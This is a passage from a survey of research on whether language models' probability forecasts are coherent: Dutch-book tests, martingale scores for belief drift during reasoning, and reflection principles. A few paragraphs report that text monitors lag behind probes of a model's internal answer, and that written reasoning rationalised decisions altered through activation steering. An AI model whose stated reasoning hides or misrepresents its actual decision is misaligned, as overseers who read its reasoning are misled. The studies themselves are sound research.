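Let pᵢ be the forecast for event i and bᵢ the bettor's stake on it, with a negative stake for a ticket that the bettor sells. If atom j occurs, the bettor gains Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ), summed over the events. The Dutch-book profit is the largest gain that the bettor can guarantee with one unit of total stake:

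Dutch-book profit = max over stakes b with Σ|bᵢ| ≤ 1, of min over atoms j, of Σ bᵢ(Mᵢⱼ − pᵢ).

With the total stake capped, this is a linear program, and standard software finds the best stakes exactly. Computing time grows polynomially with the number of events and atoms.

In one particularly incoherent set of answers, a model gave probabilities of 0.4000 to A, 0.3833 to B and 0.8167 to C. C happens exactly when A or B does, so its probability should be at most 0.7833, the sum of the other two. The best strategy is to buy a third of a ticket on each of A and B and sell a third of a ticket on C.

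| Outcome | Gain on A | Gain on B | Gain on C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| z from −1 to 0 | 0.2000 | −0.1278 | −0.0611 | 0.0111 |
| z from 0 to 1 | −0.1333 | 0.2056 | −0.0611 | 0.0111 |
| z elsewhere | −0.1333 | −0.1278 | 0.2722 | 0.0111 |

The profit also measures how far the forecasts are from being coherent. To see why, let π be a probability distribution over the atoms, so that (Mπ)ᵢ is the probability it implies for event i. The bettor's expected gain under π is Σ bᵢ((Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ). This is a weighted average of the gains in each atom, so its lowest value over all distributions is the gain in the worst atom. The bettor is therefore playing against an opponent who picks π to minimize the expected gain.

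Suppose the opponent has to pick π first. The bettor's best reply is to stake everything on the event with the largest gap between pᵢ and (Mπ)ᵢ, which earns exactly that gap. The opponent will therefore pick the distribution whose largest gap is smallest. By the minimax theorem, the value of this game does not depend on who moves first, so

Dutch-book profit = min over distributions π, of max over events i, of |(Mπ)ᵢ − pᵢ|.

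This second problem is the dual of the first. In the example, the nearest coherent forecasts are 0.4111, 0.3944 and 0.8056, each 0.0111 from the model's forecast. The doctor's six forecasts would each have to move by 3.3 percentage points to become coherent, which matches a profit of 20 cents on $6 of stakes.

For an event and its negation, the Dutch-book profit is half the difference between the forecasts' sum and 1. It is 0.05 for both (0.5, 0.6) and (0.89, 0.01), although the second pair's arbitrage score is more than five times as high. Dutch-book profit gives no extra weight to contradictions near 0 or 1, so it is a poor measure of how well a model forecasts rare disasters. Profits from separate contradictions are also not summed. If forecasts for one stock allow a profit of 0.01 and forecasts for an unrelated stock allow 0.03, the combined set allows 0.03, not 0.04. Adding questions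 to a set can raise the profit but never lower it, so scores for sets of different sizes are hard to compare.

### Fifteen models and 100 stock-days

Andrews and Sarkar chose 50 trading dates between August and December 2025 and two stocks for each date, which gave 100 stock-days. Each prompt listed a stock's previous 60 daily returns without naming the company, and asked for the probability that the next day's return would fall in a given range. Boundaries at −1, 0 and 1 standard deviations divide the possible returns into four bins. These bins can form 16 combinations, and excluding the one with no bins and the one with all four leaves 14 events. The models answered each question in a separate session.

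The study covers 365,100 elicitations from 15 models, including Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5 and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. About 95% of the elicitations came from GPT-OSS-120B, an open-weight OpenAI model that Andrews and Sarkar used for all their follow-up experiments. OpenAI released it just before the first trading date, so its training data could not have included the returns.

GPT-OSS-120B was the most coherent of the 15 models, with a mean profit of 0.0021 per unit staked, and Mistral Small 3.2 was the least coherent, with 0.199. These profits correspond to typical distances from coherence of about 0.2 and 20 percentage points. Even the smaller profit is too large to be explained by rounding, which can account for at most 0.00005 because the models answered to four decimal places. The profit against GPT-OSS-120B reached 0.001 on 48 of the 100 stock-days and 0.01 on six.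 Of the 105 pairs of models, 101 differed significantly in profit, but only 32 did in Brier score. The more coherent models tended to be more accurate (rank correlation 0.91).

The worked example suggests that some of this incoherence comes from miscounting. Its three forecasts equal 24/60, 23/60 and 49/60, and the prompt listed 60 returns. The model apparently counted the past returns in each range and reported the shares, but 24 and 23 add up to 47, not 49. That two-day error is enough to produce the whole profit. Two of the follow-up experiments fit this explanation. When the prompt included the correct counts for the four bins, the profit against GPT-OSS-120B fell. When the prompt instead told the model to count the returns itself and then apply judgement, the profit rose considerably. On this task, then, the Dutch-book profit partly measures how carefully the model does arithmetic.

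Questions that linked two stocks or several days made the forecasts less coherent. For pairs of stocks, Andrews and Sarkar asked about each stock separately and then about all 16 combinations of their bins. Adding the combinations raised the mean profit by 0.0024, more than the entire profit on the original 14 questions. Some increase is unsurprising, since extra questions cannot lower the profit. But the longer prompt, which showed the returns of both stocks, also made the answers about each one less coherent.

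A further experiment removed both complications by comparing sets of eight questions. In the linked sets, four of the questions split one event into all its possible cases. For example, the event that stock A falls sharply was split by which of four bins stock B lands in, so the four probabilities must sum to the probability that A falls sharply. In the dispersed sets, the four cases came from different events and never covered all of any one event, so no such sum applied. Profit was 0.0010 higher on the linked sets than on the dispersed sets for two stocks, and 0.0021 higher in a similar comparison for two days. So denser logical relations expose more incoherence even when the number of questions stays the same.

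Andrews and Sarkar also asked about the return on a single trading day two, five or ten years ahead, assuming the company would still be listed. The profits were 0.0080, 0.0070 and 0.0077, between three and four times the next-day profit.

### What the prompt changes

Coherence depended strongly on how Andrews and Sarkar asked the questions. When a single prompt contained all 14, the profit against GPT-OSS-120B fell almost to zero, and rounding could explain the remaining profit. Asking about an event and its complement together also improved coherence, but pairing less closely related events reduced it.

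As with the Prophet Arena checks, a model that sees all the questions together can make its answers add up. In *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors*, Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) therefore ask the model about each alternative separately, and treat any excess in its total confidence over 100% as a sign that it knows little about the subject. In a test of the small model Qwen3-8B on trivia questions with ten candidate answers each, the total tended to be higher when the model's own answer was wrong.

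Extra information often reduced coherence. Naming the company raised the profit slightly, and adding a recent headline about it raised the profit substantially. A headline is a reason to change the forecasts, but the new ones should still be consistent with each other. Most of the seven irrelevant remarks that Andrews and Sarkar tried also raised the profit, in some cases about tenfold. In these remarks, the user mentioned things like having had coffee that morning or having a phone battery at 70%. The profit rose most when the user said they felt optimistic, and when they claimed to know little about forecasting but to have a gut feeling that the probability was around 70%.

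Slight suggestibility is enough to produce a tenfold increase. The remark about 70% accompanied every question, including those about an event and its complement. If a model would otherwise give each of these 50%, and the remark pulls both answers a tenth of the way towards 70%, both become 52%. That gives a profit of 0.02, about ten times the mean without the remark.

Averaging several answers to the same question helped only a little, because GPT-OSS-120B gave the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions. Its contradictions were mostly stable, unlike the random variation that may explain much of o1-mini's inconsistency on simple checks. Andrews and Sarkar ran these experiments only on GPT-OSS-120B, which they had picked partly because early tests suggested that it was unusually coherent. The effects of wording could well differ in other models.

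### Beliefs or answering habits

If a remark about a phone battery can change a forecast, the forecast may not express a belief. Andrews and Sarkar claim only that coherence is a property of a model's responses, which may or may not correspond to beliefs. Other researchers have looked for beliefs by comparing models' stated probabilities with their decisions.

Older models did badly on this comparison. In *Knowing What You Know Is Not Enough*, Pal, Kitanovski and colleagues (2025) asked seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro, about Metaculus questions and then had them bet on the same questions at the market price. The prompt stressed that the bets should follow the model's beliefs. No model chose the side implied by its stated confidence more than 79% of the time, and the GPT models chose the opposite side more often than not. Most models had bet correctly on a fair coin, so they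 understood the task. Seeing the market price gave a model reason to move towards that price but not past it, so it cannot explain switching sides. The bets were fairly stable, with about 90% agreement between two versions of the instructions.

The strongest recent models are much more consistent. Smolin and Wilder (2026), in *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, gave each model 16 prompts about each of 500 cases in three domains: screening for kidney disease, the deception game Werewolf, and experiments in social science. Some prompts asked for a probability and others for a decision or a bet. They used a model's answers to some of the prompts to infer a single number for each case, which they interpret as the model's degree of belief, and then used that number to predict the remaining answers. For highly capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80% to 95%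 of the time, compared with 50% by chance. In the best models, the answer to one direct question about the probability accounted for more than 90% of this predictive power.

Smolin and Wilder also described the same decision in three ways: as a probability threshold, as a trade-off between two kinds of error, and as a bet. Weaker models often required a higher probability before acting when the decision was framed as a bet. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Terra showed hardly any such difference.

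However, these results concern one event at a time. A model that exaggerated every probability by the same rule would still rank the cases correctly, and a single number would still predict its answers, but its forecasts for an event and its negation would sum to more than 1. Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) tested both kinds of consistency on four medical tasks in *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another*. For every combination of model and task, the model's diagnosis contained information about the patient's true condition that was missing from its stated probability, though the amount was small for the strongest models. Models that did well on this test did not necessarily do well on a version of the expected-evidence check.

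Matta, Naphade and Zou (2026), in *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models*, reach the more negative conclusion that current confidence estimates are not coherent probabilities. Models gave lower confidence on the logically easier of two questions 31% of the time, and common calibration methods left such violations unchanged. This is compatible with Smolin and Wilder's findings, because a strong model's stated probability for a question can be a good guide to how the model will act on it and still be inconsistent with its probabilities for related questions.

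Some contradictions may be reasonable. Wang and Stengel-Eskin describe a model that knows nothing about a man called Kang Ji-hwan and gives 60% both to the claim that he was born in 1980 and to the claim that he was born in 1990. People often have a reason for mentioning a particular year, so each claim gives the model some evidence for its year. The two answers therefore rest on different information, although a bettor could still profit by betting against both claims.

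A tester has to decide which differences between prompts should matter. Andrews recommends giving the model one fixed role for each batch of questions, such as a weather forecaster, because it is unclear whether probabilities should agree across roles. Andrews does count it as a violation when merely rewording a prompt changes the answer.

### When there are too many atoms

The linear program is fast only if the list of atoms is short. Four days with four bins each give 256 atoms, which a computer can handle easily. But thirty yes-or-no questions can produce more than a billion atoms, and each further question can double the number.

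Finger describes the general problem, in which each event is a logical formula such as "gene 1 or gene 2" and the task is to decide whether the stated probabilities are coherent. This problem, called probabilistic satisfiability, is NP-complete, so a positive answer is easy to check, but no known method finds the answer quickly in every large case. Checking is easy because any coherent set of k forecasts fits some distribution that uses at most k + 1 atoms, and the probabilities in such a short list can be added up quickly. Finding the list is hard because the problem includes ordinary logical satisfiability. If every forecast is 100%, the forecasts are coherent exactly when all the formulas can be true together.

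A solver can avoid listing every atom. It starts with a few, solves the linear program, and uses a logic solver to look for another atom that would improve the solution. It repeats these steps until the forecasts fit or no such atom remains. This can still take too long on a large set of questions with many overlapping conditions.

*Understanding as No-Arbitrage* (Dragonevskiy, 2026) proposes a weaker standard that is easier to test, in which each bettor may combine bets on at most k claims. Bettors limited to two claims can exploit inconsistent prices on an event and its negation, or two different prices for the same claim. With three claims, they can also exploit inconsistent prices on a conjunction and its parts, or on a chain such as "A is larger than B, B is larger than C, so A is larger than C". Logical induction, an earlier theory of reasoning, similarly limits the computing power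 of the bettors.

The computation stays manageable for a fixed k. A hundred claims contain 161,700 groups of three, and each group needs only a small linear program. By the same duality as before, the most that bettors limited to k claims can earn equals the largest distance from coherence within any single group they may bet on. A model that passes is locally coherent, which is a weaker condition than full coherence. In the doctor's example, bettors limited to five claims can earn nothing, but bettors allowed six can earn 0.033 per unit staked. Paleka and colleagues' checks cover groups of two to four forecasts, so they too test only local coherence.

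### One claim at two prices

Dragonevskiy also argues that training a model to predict text can itself cause incoherence. Imagine that two authors wrote equal amounts of the training text. One always asserts a certain claim, the other always denies it, and their styles differ. Suppose that 80% of the first author's passages are formal and 20% casual, and that the proportions are reversed for the second. A model that predicts this text perfectly will, after a formal opening, expect the claim with probability

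(0.5 × 0.8) / (0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2) = 0.8.

After a casual opening, the same calculation gives 0.2. The model is coherent within each style, giving the claim and its negation 80% and 20% after a formal opening and 20% and 80% after a casual one. But a bettor can ask casually to buy a ticket that pays $1 if the claim is true for 20 cents, then ask formally to sell an identical ticket for 80 cents. The payouts cancel, leaving a profit of 60 cents on two one-dollar bets, or 0.3 per unit staked. More data or a larger model would not close the gap, because 80% and 20% are the correct predictions for this text.

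Style is evidence about who is writing, and a good forecaster should use evidence, so one could object that a model whose answers vary with style is not making a mistake. Dragonevskiy accepts this for the training text but replies that people using the model choose the style or language freely, so their choice carries no information about whether the claim is true. Training on text prediction never compares the model's answers to one claim in two contexts, so it does not train the model to answer consistently. On this view, the fault is a mismatch between what training rewards and what users need, and correcting it requires a training signal that compares contexts.

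The reply works only for differences that are irrelevant. Someone who asks about a disease in medical vocabulary may be a doctor with a patient in mind, in which case the wording carries some information. The example also describes a model that has only learned to predict text, whereas developers train chat models further to answer questions.

Dragonevskiy measured the effect in four small chat models, reading each probability from the model's first answer token. The claims were mostly facts and comparisons, such as which of two mountains is higher, not forecasts. The models answered yes or no in Russian in one format, and true or false in English in the other.

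| Model | Median profit within one format | Mean profit across the two formats |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 0.024 | 0.151 |
| Qwen2.5-3B | 0.000 | 0.021 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 0.0001 | 0.064 |
| SmolLM3-3B | 0.019 | 0.070 |

A mean profit of 0.151 implies that the smallest model's two probabilities for the same claim differed by about 30 percentage points on average. The contrast between the columns is somewhat exaggerated, because a minority of large contradictions can raise a mean without affecting the median. On negation pairs alone, the median profit against Qwen2.5-7B was 0.038 in the Russian format and 0.105 in the English one. That model also gave probabilities close to 0 or 1 for most claims, including claims about invented objects. Such answers can satisfy many logical rules without reflecting any knowledge. The model's contradictions were concentrated in comparisons of mountain heights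 and river lengths, and it was almost perfectly coherent on capital cities.

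## Whether beliefs drift predictably during reasoning

The bets in the last section exploit contradictions between a model's answers to separate prompts. A model can also contradict itself within one answer, if its probability after reasoning differs predictably from its starting probability. If reasoning usually raises a forecast of 60% to 70%, either the first forecast was too low or the reasoning goes wrong. *Martingale Score*, by He, Qiu, Shirado and Sap, presents a test for this kind of drift.

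### How the score works

The tested model writes out its reasoning, called a chain of thought, in steps separated by blank lines. A second model, the judge, reads the question and the steps, and assigns a probability before the first step and after each later one. In the main experiments, the judge was OpenAI's GPT-4o. The researchers did not ask the tested models for their own probabilities because they consider these an unreliable guide to a model's confidence.

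Let b be the belief at one point (the prior belief) and Δb the change from there to a later point. The researchers fit a straight line to all the pairs,

Δb = β₀ + M × b + error,

and its slope M is the martingale score:

M = Σ (Δbᵢ − mean Δb)(bᵢ − mean b) / Σ (bᵢ − mean b)².

Suppose a model states its beliefs on five questions before and after reasoning. Its mean prior belief is 0.5, and its mean update is zero.

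| Question | Prior belief | Posterior belief | Update | Prior minus 0.5 | Product of the last two |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −0.06 | −0.30 | 0.018 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.31 | +0.01 | −0.20 | −0.002 |
| 3 | 0.50 | 0.52 | +0.02 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.70 | 0.69 | −0.01 | +0.20 | −0.002 |
| 5 | 0.80 | 0.84 | +0.04 | +0.30 | 0.012 |

The products sum to 0.026 and the squares of the fifth column sum to 0.26, so M is 0.10. The fitted update rises by one point for every ten-point increase in the prior belief. Forecasts tend to rise during the reasoning for likely events and fall for unlikely ones, although those for questions 2 and 4 moved slightly the other way. With only five questions, the slope has a standard error of 0.06, so this pattern could easily be due to chance.

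The published scores apply to a single reasoning step, but the effect can accumulate over several. If the fitted line crosses zero at 50% and each step follows it exactly, ten steps will move a 60% forecast to about 76% with a slope of 0.10, or to about 65% with a slope of 0.04.

### Six models, three kinds of question

The researchers tested GPT-4o, DeepSeek V3, DeepSeek R1, Gemini 2.0 Flash, and two versions of Llama 4 on three sets of questions. The first set contained forecasting questions from Metaculus and the prediction market Polymarket. The second came from r/ChangeMyView, a Reddit forum where people post opinions and invite others to argue against them. In the third, the model played a senior reviewer for the machine learning conference ICLR and decided whether to accept a paper based on its abstract and reviews.

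Each model was tested with three system prompts. One was empty, one told the model to consider that it might be wrong, and the "prior-conforming" prompt told it to argue only for its existing view. The models reasoned in two formats, chain of thought and a debate in which two copies of the same model took opposite sides. This gave 18 setups per format for each kind of question.

| Questions | Chain of thought, mean score | Significantly positive | Debate, mean score | Significantly positive |
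|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasting | 0.037 | 15 of 18 | −0.010 | 0 of 18 |
| r/ChangeMyView | 0.103 | 18 of 18 | 0.072 | 4 of 18 |
| ICLR decisions | 0.086 | 15 of 18 | 0.143 | 11 of 18 |

With chain of thought, 51 of the 54 scores were positive. The three negative scores were all for ICLR decisions, and the mean of 0.086 for that group appears to leave out their minus signs. Including them lowers the mean to about 0.057.

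On forecasting questions, the prompts had the expected effect. The mean chain-of-thought score was 0.018 with the prompt that encouraged self-criticism, 0.031 with no prompt, and 0.062 with the prior-conforming prompt. This suggests that the score responds to one-sided reasoning. But on ICLR decisions, all three negative scores, including −0.149 for DeepSeek V3, came from the prior-conforming prompt, even though it told the models to do what the score is supposed to detect.

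Debate removed the drift on forecasting questions, where 12 of the 18 scores were slightly negative and none differed significantly from zero. The researchers conclude from a regression over all their data that debate reduces entrenchment. This conclusion does not hold for ICLR decisions, where debate had the higher score in 13 of the 18 comparisons. The two formats may also divide the text differently, since one debater's speech can contain several steps of argument, which would affect a score calculated per step.

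### Entrenchment or a timid first answer

The researchers define belief entrenchment by the statistical pattern, but they also present it as a measure of confirmation bias, the human habit of favouring evidence for what one already believes. A positive slope does not establish confirmation bias. For example, a forecaster whose considered opinions on five questions are 30%, 40%, 50%, 60% and 70% would also show a positive slope if its first answers were a fifth closer to 50%.

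| First answer | Answer after reasoning | Update |
|---|---|---|
| 0.34 | 0.30 | −0.04 |
| 0.42 | 0.40 | −0.02 |
| 0.50 | 0.50 | 0 |
| 0.58 | 0.60 | +0.02 |
| 0.66 | 0.70 | +0.04 |

The martingale score is 0.25, far above any of the means in the study, but it doesn't show whether reasoning improved the forecasts. If the final answers are right, reasoning corrected a timid first answer. If the first answers are right, reasoning made the forecaster overconfident. Both cases violate the martingale property, but the forecaster should trust its reasoning more in the first case and less in the second.

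Outcomes can distinguish the two cases. Among events first forecast at 66%, about 70% should happen if the first answers were too close to 50%, and about 66% if the reasoning made the forecasts too extreme. But if the true chance is 70%, moving from 66% to 70% improves the expected Brier score by only 0.0016, and a tester would need about 2,100 independent questions of this kind for the average improvement to reach twice its standard error.

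The researchers found that setups with larger scores tended to have worse Brier scores, which gives some support to the entrenchment reading. They also found that reasoning moved beliefs slightly closer to the truth on average. This is weak evidence for the other reading, because they measured closeness by the plain distance between the probability and the outcome, which rewards exaggeration. For an event with a true chance of 66%, moving the forecast from 66% to 70% reduces the expected distance from 0.449 to 0.436 but worsens the expected Brier score.

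An experiment could test for entrenchment without waiting for outcomes by randomizing where the model's reasoning starts. The tester would begin the reasoning with a sentence that leans towards yes in half the runs and towards no in the other half, then let the model continue. A model that entrenches should move further in the direction of the inserted sentence, whereas one that is only underconfident at first should reach the same final forecast in both halves. The method works only if the model treats the sentence as part of its own reasoning and not as a hint from the user.

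### What measurement noise does

Akke, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains*, point out that noise in the measured beliefs pushes the martingale score down. If the judge happens to score a belief five points too high, the next score will probably be lower even if the model's belief has not changed. Noise therefore tends to make measured beliefs fall after a high prior and rise after a low one.

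To see how large the effect is, write each measured belief as the true belief plus an independent error with variance σ². The error in the prior enters the update with a minus sign, since the update is the later reading minus the earlier one. For a forecaster with no real drift, the covariance between prior and update is then −σ², and the variance of the measured priors is V + σ², where V is the variance of the true beliefs. The slope tends towards

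−σ² / (V + σ²).

If true beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 percentage points and the errors have a standard deviation of 5 points, the slope is −0.038, which would be enough to cancel the whole average drift found on forecasting questions.

Akke and colleagues checked this on a simulated agent that updated perfectly. With noise added, its score was −0.035, which would wrongly suggest that it overreacted. They then replaced the ordinary slope with

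Cov(Δbₜ, bₜ₋₁) / Cov(bₜ, bₜ₋₁),

where bₜ₋₁ is the belief one step before the prior. The error in that earlier reading has no connection with the errors in the two readings that make up the update, so it cannot create a false slope. The corrected score was 0.002, indistinguishable from zero. (Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 first noticed the noise problem while searching their code for bugs, though its proposed correction was incomplete.)

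It is hard to say how much this affects the original results. GPT-4o's readings correlated at 0.78 with those of DeepSeek V3 on almost 25,000 beliefs, and at about 0.75 with those of two other models. For two human judges, who read about 20 questions each, the correlations were 0.88 and 0.72. If all the disagreement came from independent errors in each reading, a correlation of 0.78 would imply a downward bias of about 0.22. The real bias is probably much smaller, because a judge that rates an event as too likely will tend to do so at every step, and a constant error cancels out of the update. But noise could still hide some entrenchment, including in the debates on forecasting questions.

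### Whose belief the judge reports

Another problem is that the instructions tell the judge to give its own assessment as an independent observer, including an initial belief before it considers any of the reasoning. The starting point is therefore GPT-4o's opinion of the question, even when the reasoning comes from Llama or DeepSeek. Strictly speaking, the score measures how far the judge's opinion moves in a predictable direction as the judge reads the reasoning.

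This could explain the odd results on ICLR decisions. Suppose a model that must argue for its existing view supports acceptance for nearly every paper. A judge that starts at 20% for one paper and 80% for another will then move up a lot on the first and only a little on the second. The slope will be negative even though the reasoning is completely one-sided. Nobody has tested this explanation, but one could by also recording the tested model's own first answer.

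The judge also receives all the steps at once. It is instructed to base each belief only on the text up to that point, but it may be unable to ignore an ending it has already read. Any such leak raises the score, because the supposed prior already contains part of the update. For example, a forecaster with no drift, whose beliefs have a standard deviation of 25 points and whose updates have one of 15, would score about 0.06 if a fifth of each update leaked into the prior. That is higher than the forecasting average. Agreement between judges does not rule out this problem, since they all did the same task and may share the same hindsight bias. Revealing the steps to the judge one at a time would avoid it.

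Even a perfect reader of a model's reasoning may be late to discover what the model believes. *Reasoning Theater* (2026) compares three ways of finding a model's answer partway through its reasoning: a probe that decodes it from the model's internal activations, an instruction to stop and answer immediately, and a monitor that reads the text. On MMLU, which consists mostly of recall questions, the probe and the forced answers were often accurate long before the monitor could identify the answer. The study's measure of this gap was 0.417 for DeepSeek R1 on MMLU but only 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond, a set of harder science questions.

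Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, found something similar for decisions about whether to use a tool. A simple probe could predict the decision with high confidence, in some cases before the model had written any reasoning. When they altered the activations that encode the decision, the models' behaviour changed in 7% to 79% of examples, depending on the model and the test, and the written reasoning often justified the new decision.

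If forecasting works the same way, a judge may see a belief form gradually when the model held it from the start. The judge's early readings will then resemble underconfident first answers, and the score will be positive even though the model's belief never changed. Forecasting questions have no answer to recall, so they may be closer to the hard science questions, where the gap almost disappeared. Stopping the model after each step and asking it for a probability would help settle this, but it would rely on the stated probabilities that the judge was meant to replace.

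### What a score of zero can hide

A model's updates can be predictable even when its score is zero. If every forecast rises by five points during reasoning, the slope is zero because the update doesn't depend on the prior belief, and the drift appears only in the intercept β₀. Adding five points to every first answer, or subtracting five from every later one, could improve such a forecaster.

Opposite tendencies can also cancel. With the prior beliefs from the first example, a model might move 20% and 80% two points toward 50%, to 22% and 78%, move 30% and 70% three points away from 50%, to 27% and 73%, and leave 50% unchanged. Anyone who knows this pattern can predict every update exactly, but the products in the formula, in order from the lowest prior to the highest, are −0.006, +0.006, 0, +0.006 and −0.006, which add up to zero.

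The martingale property requires the average update to be zero at every level of prior belief, so a plot of average updates for forecasts near 10%, 20% and so on would reveal both faults. The property also requires that nothing else the forecaster already knows predict the update. A regression on prior belief alone does not test this. If forecasts about elections always rise during reasoning and forecasts about sport always fall by the same amount, the overall slope and intercept may both be zero, even though the topic predicts the direction of every update.

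### Models trained to reason

The study mostly used models that reason step by step only when prompted to. It did not systematically test models trained to reason by reinforcement learning, which rewards them for correct answers, and left that for future work. Models trained this way now do most serious forecasting.

DeepSeek R1, the study's one clear example of a reasoning model, drifted least. On r/ChangeMyView, its average chain-of-thought score was 0.051, against 0.112 for the other five models, and it had the lowest score under all three prompts. Its updates were also more likely than the others' to move towards the truth. This is encouraging, but a result from one model is not enough to establish that the training was responsible. R1 also reasons at length before it writes its visible answer, so if the judge read only that answer, much of the change in belief may have happened before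 the text it scored.

*DERELAB* (2026) provides some related evidence from puzzles about rules with exceptions, in which later information conflicts with a model's earlier conclusion. It reports significant confirmation bias in 17 of 19 combinations of model and puzzle type. One of the two apparent exceptions, a version of Google's Gemma 4, resulted from the order of the questions. In Qwen3-32B, which can run with or without extended reasoning, turning the reasoning on suppressed the bias. This comparison within one model is cleaner than the one between R1 and its competitors, but the puzzles have definite answers and involve new information, unlike a forecast that changes through reflection alone.

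Akke and colleagues applied the martingale score to five newer reasoning models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6, as the models chose chemistry and biology experiments. After correction for noise, the scores were negative, the opposite of entrenchment. But the models received new experimental results between readings, so the scores describe how they responded to data. No one seems to have directly tested current reasoning models with the noise correction and without new data.

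### Whether thinking alone must obey the rule

The first section derived the martingale property for a forecaster who is waiting for evidence, but a model that is only thinking receives no new evidence. An ideal reasoner would already have drawn every conclusion from what it knows, so further thought would never change its beliefs. Every real reasoner fails that standard, so the standard can't be used to tell good reasoning from bad.

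A weaker standard lets a reasoner be uncertain about the result of a computation, and it is reasonable to expect such a reasoner's beliefs to satisfy the martingale property. For example, about 3.7% of twelve-digit numbers are prime, so a person who sees one chosen at random and has no time for arithmetic can sensibly put the chance that it is prime at 3.7%. After enough calculation, the belief will be 0% or 100%, but over many such numbers the average will still be 3.7%. If the person's first answer is always 10%, their belief will fall to 3.7% on average, even though they have learned no new facts about the world.

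Van Fraassen proposed a general rule of this kind in 1984, which philosophers call the reflection principle. If P₀ is a person's present probability and P₁ the later one, the principle requires

P₀(A, given that P₁(A) = r) = r.

A person who learns only that she will later put the chance of rain at 80% should put it at 80% now. By the same principle, if she does not know what she will later think, her current probability should equal the average of the probabilities she might later hold, weighted by how likely she thinks each one is. This martingale property applies whether her belief changes through evidence or through thought.

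Van Fraassen defended the principle with a Dutch book. Suppose a forecaster assigns a 50% chance that further reasoning will bring its forecast for A to 80%. Conditional on that happening, it now gives A a probability of only 60%. A bettor makes two bets with the forecaster now, and a third if the forecast reaches 80%. The table shows the bettor's gains in cents.

| Bet | Forecast reaches 80%, A true | Forecast reaches 80%, A false | Forecast does not reach 80% |
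|---|---|---|---|
| Buy a $1 ticket on A for 60 cents, cancelled unless the forecast reaches 80% | +40 | −60 | 0 |
| Pay 10 cents for a ticket worth 20 cents if the forecast does not reach 80% | −10 | −10 | +10 |
| Later, sell the forecaster a $1 ticket on A for 80 cents | −20 | +80 | no bet |
| Total | +10 | +10 | +10 |

Few philosophers accept the principle without restrictions. Briggs (2009), in *Distorted Reflection*, describes a drug that makes people 99% certain they can fly by flapping their arms. A person who knows she is about to take it should not become 99% certain now. Some philosophers conclude that Dutch books across time prove nothing, since a person's beliefs today need not be consistent with her beliefs tomorrow. Maher (1992), in *Diachronic Rationality*, rejects both the principle and the Dutch book argument for it. But Rescorla (2016), in *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch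 Books*, notes that a very similar argument supports the ordinary rule for updating on evidence, which most of these philosophers want to keep.

Briggs keeps the updating rule and restricts reflection. On this account, the principle applies only to people who are certain that they will respond correctly to true evidence. For anyone else, the Dutch book reveals self-doubt rather than incoherence. Believing both a claim and its negation is incoherent, but a person who only suspects that she holds such a pair of beliefs may be consistent, and may even have good grounds for the suspicion.

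Briggs also gives a formula for people who expect to go wrong, which subtracts the expected error from their later belief. For example, a magician named Persi says he knows how a fair coin landed. You think there is a 90% chance that he knows and a 10% chance that he is guessing. He is so persuasive that if he says heads, you will become certain of it. The evidence will then justify only 95%, which is the 90% chance that he knows plus half of the 10% chance that he is guessing. The expected error is 5 points, so if you suppose that you will become certain of heads, you should now give heads a probability of 95%.

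A model's written reasoning can be persuasive in the same way. If the forecaster that moves from 66% to 70% reasons soundly, reflection applies, and its first answer should have been 70%. If its reasoning exaggerates the probability by four points, it is right to say 66% at first, even if it can foresee that it will later say 70%. The error is then in the later answer. Data are still needed to tell which answer is better, because the philosophical argument alone does not settle it.

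### A result about reasoning in the limit

*Logical Induction* (2016), by Scott Garrabrant and colleagues, derives a version of the martingale property for a reasoner that learns only by thinking. It describes an imaginary market in mathematical claims, whose daily prices are the reasoner's probabilities. A separate process slowly proves theorems while computer programs with limited running time trade on the claims. The reasoner is a logical inductor if no such program can make unlimited profits while risking only a limited loss.

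The reasoner therefore cannot keep expecting its own prices to move in one direction. If today's prices were repeatedly lower than the prices it expected for a later day, a trader could buy early, sell later and repeat the trade forever. The "no expected net update" theorem shows that the gap between the present price and the expected future price shrinks towards zero as the days pass. A related theorem on self-trust resembles the reflection principle. Roughly, the reasoner already gives a claim a probability of at least about 80%, conditional on its future price for that claim being above 80%. *A Formal Approach to the Problem of Logical Non-Omniscience* (2017), a shorter account of the theory, stresses that the reasoner can use its future beliefs this way only with limited precision.

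The theorem shows that the martingale property can make sense without new data, but it does not establish how a model should update within one stretch of reasoning. The theorem applies in the limit of unlimited time, so a logical inductor would remain one even if its prices for the first million days were replaced with nonsense. A chain of thought may have only ten steps. The traders also need an endless series of opportunities, so they cannot exploit a single predictable change on one question. The theorem is also about the reasoner's own expectations of its future prices, whereas the martingale score uses the updates that actually occur.

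The trader's argument does apply to a large set of forecasts. If a model answers thousands of questions and its beliefs keep moving outward at the same rate, anyone with a record of past answers can predict the later forecast from the first one. The first forecast could easily account for this movement but does not. A persistent slope is therefore a defect in a forecasting system, even though any single update may not be a mistake.

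How much drift a tester finds still depends on how they define belief. *BRIAR* (2026), a method for training models on problems with checkable answers, assigns each point in a chain of thought the probability that the model will reach a correct answer if it continues from there. This quantity is always a martingale because it is defined as an average over everything the model might write next. If a forecaster's belief were defined in the same way, as the average final probability over many continuations, it would never drift predictably, even if the reasoning were biased.

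A tester can estimate drift by running the same question twenty times and comparing the model's average final forecast with its average forecast before reasoning. This measures drift separately for each question, so it catches a constant rise or a curved pattern that the martingale score would miss. Averaging also removes most of the random error, and the method needs no judge if the model states its own probabilities.

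## How forecasts change when news and data arrive

A forecaster that learns something new should usually change its probability, so a test has to establish whether the change was the right size. A forecaster underreacts if it changes its probability less than the evidence justifies, and overreacts if it changes it more. Researchers test for both by comparing a model's revisions with those of human forecasters, by checking whether the revisions predict later errors, or by comparing how far the model's probability moved with how much its uncertainty fell.

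### Revisions and later errors

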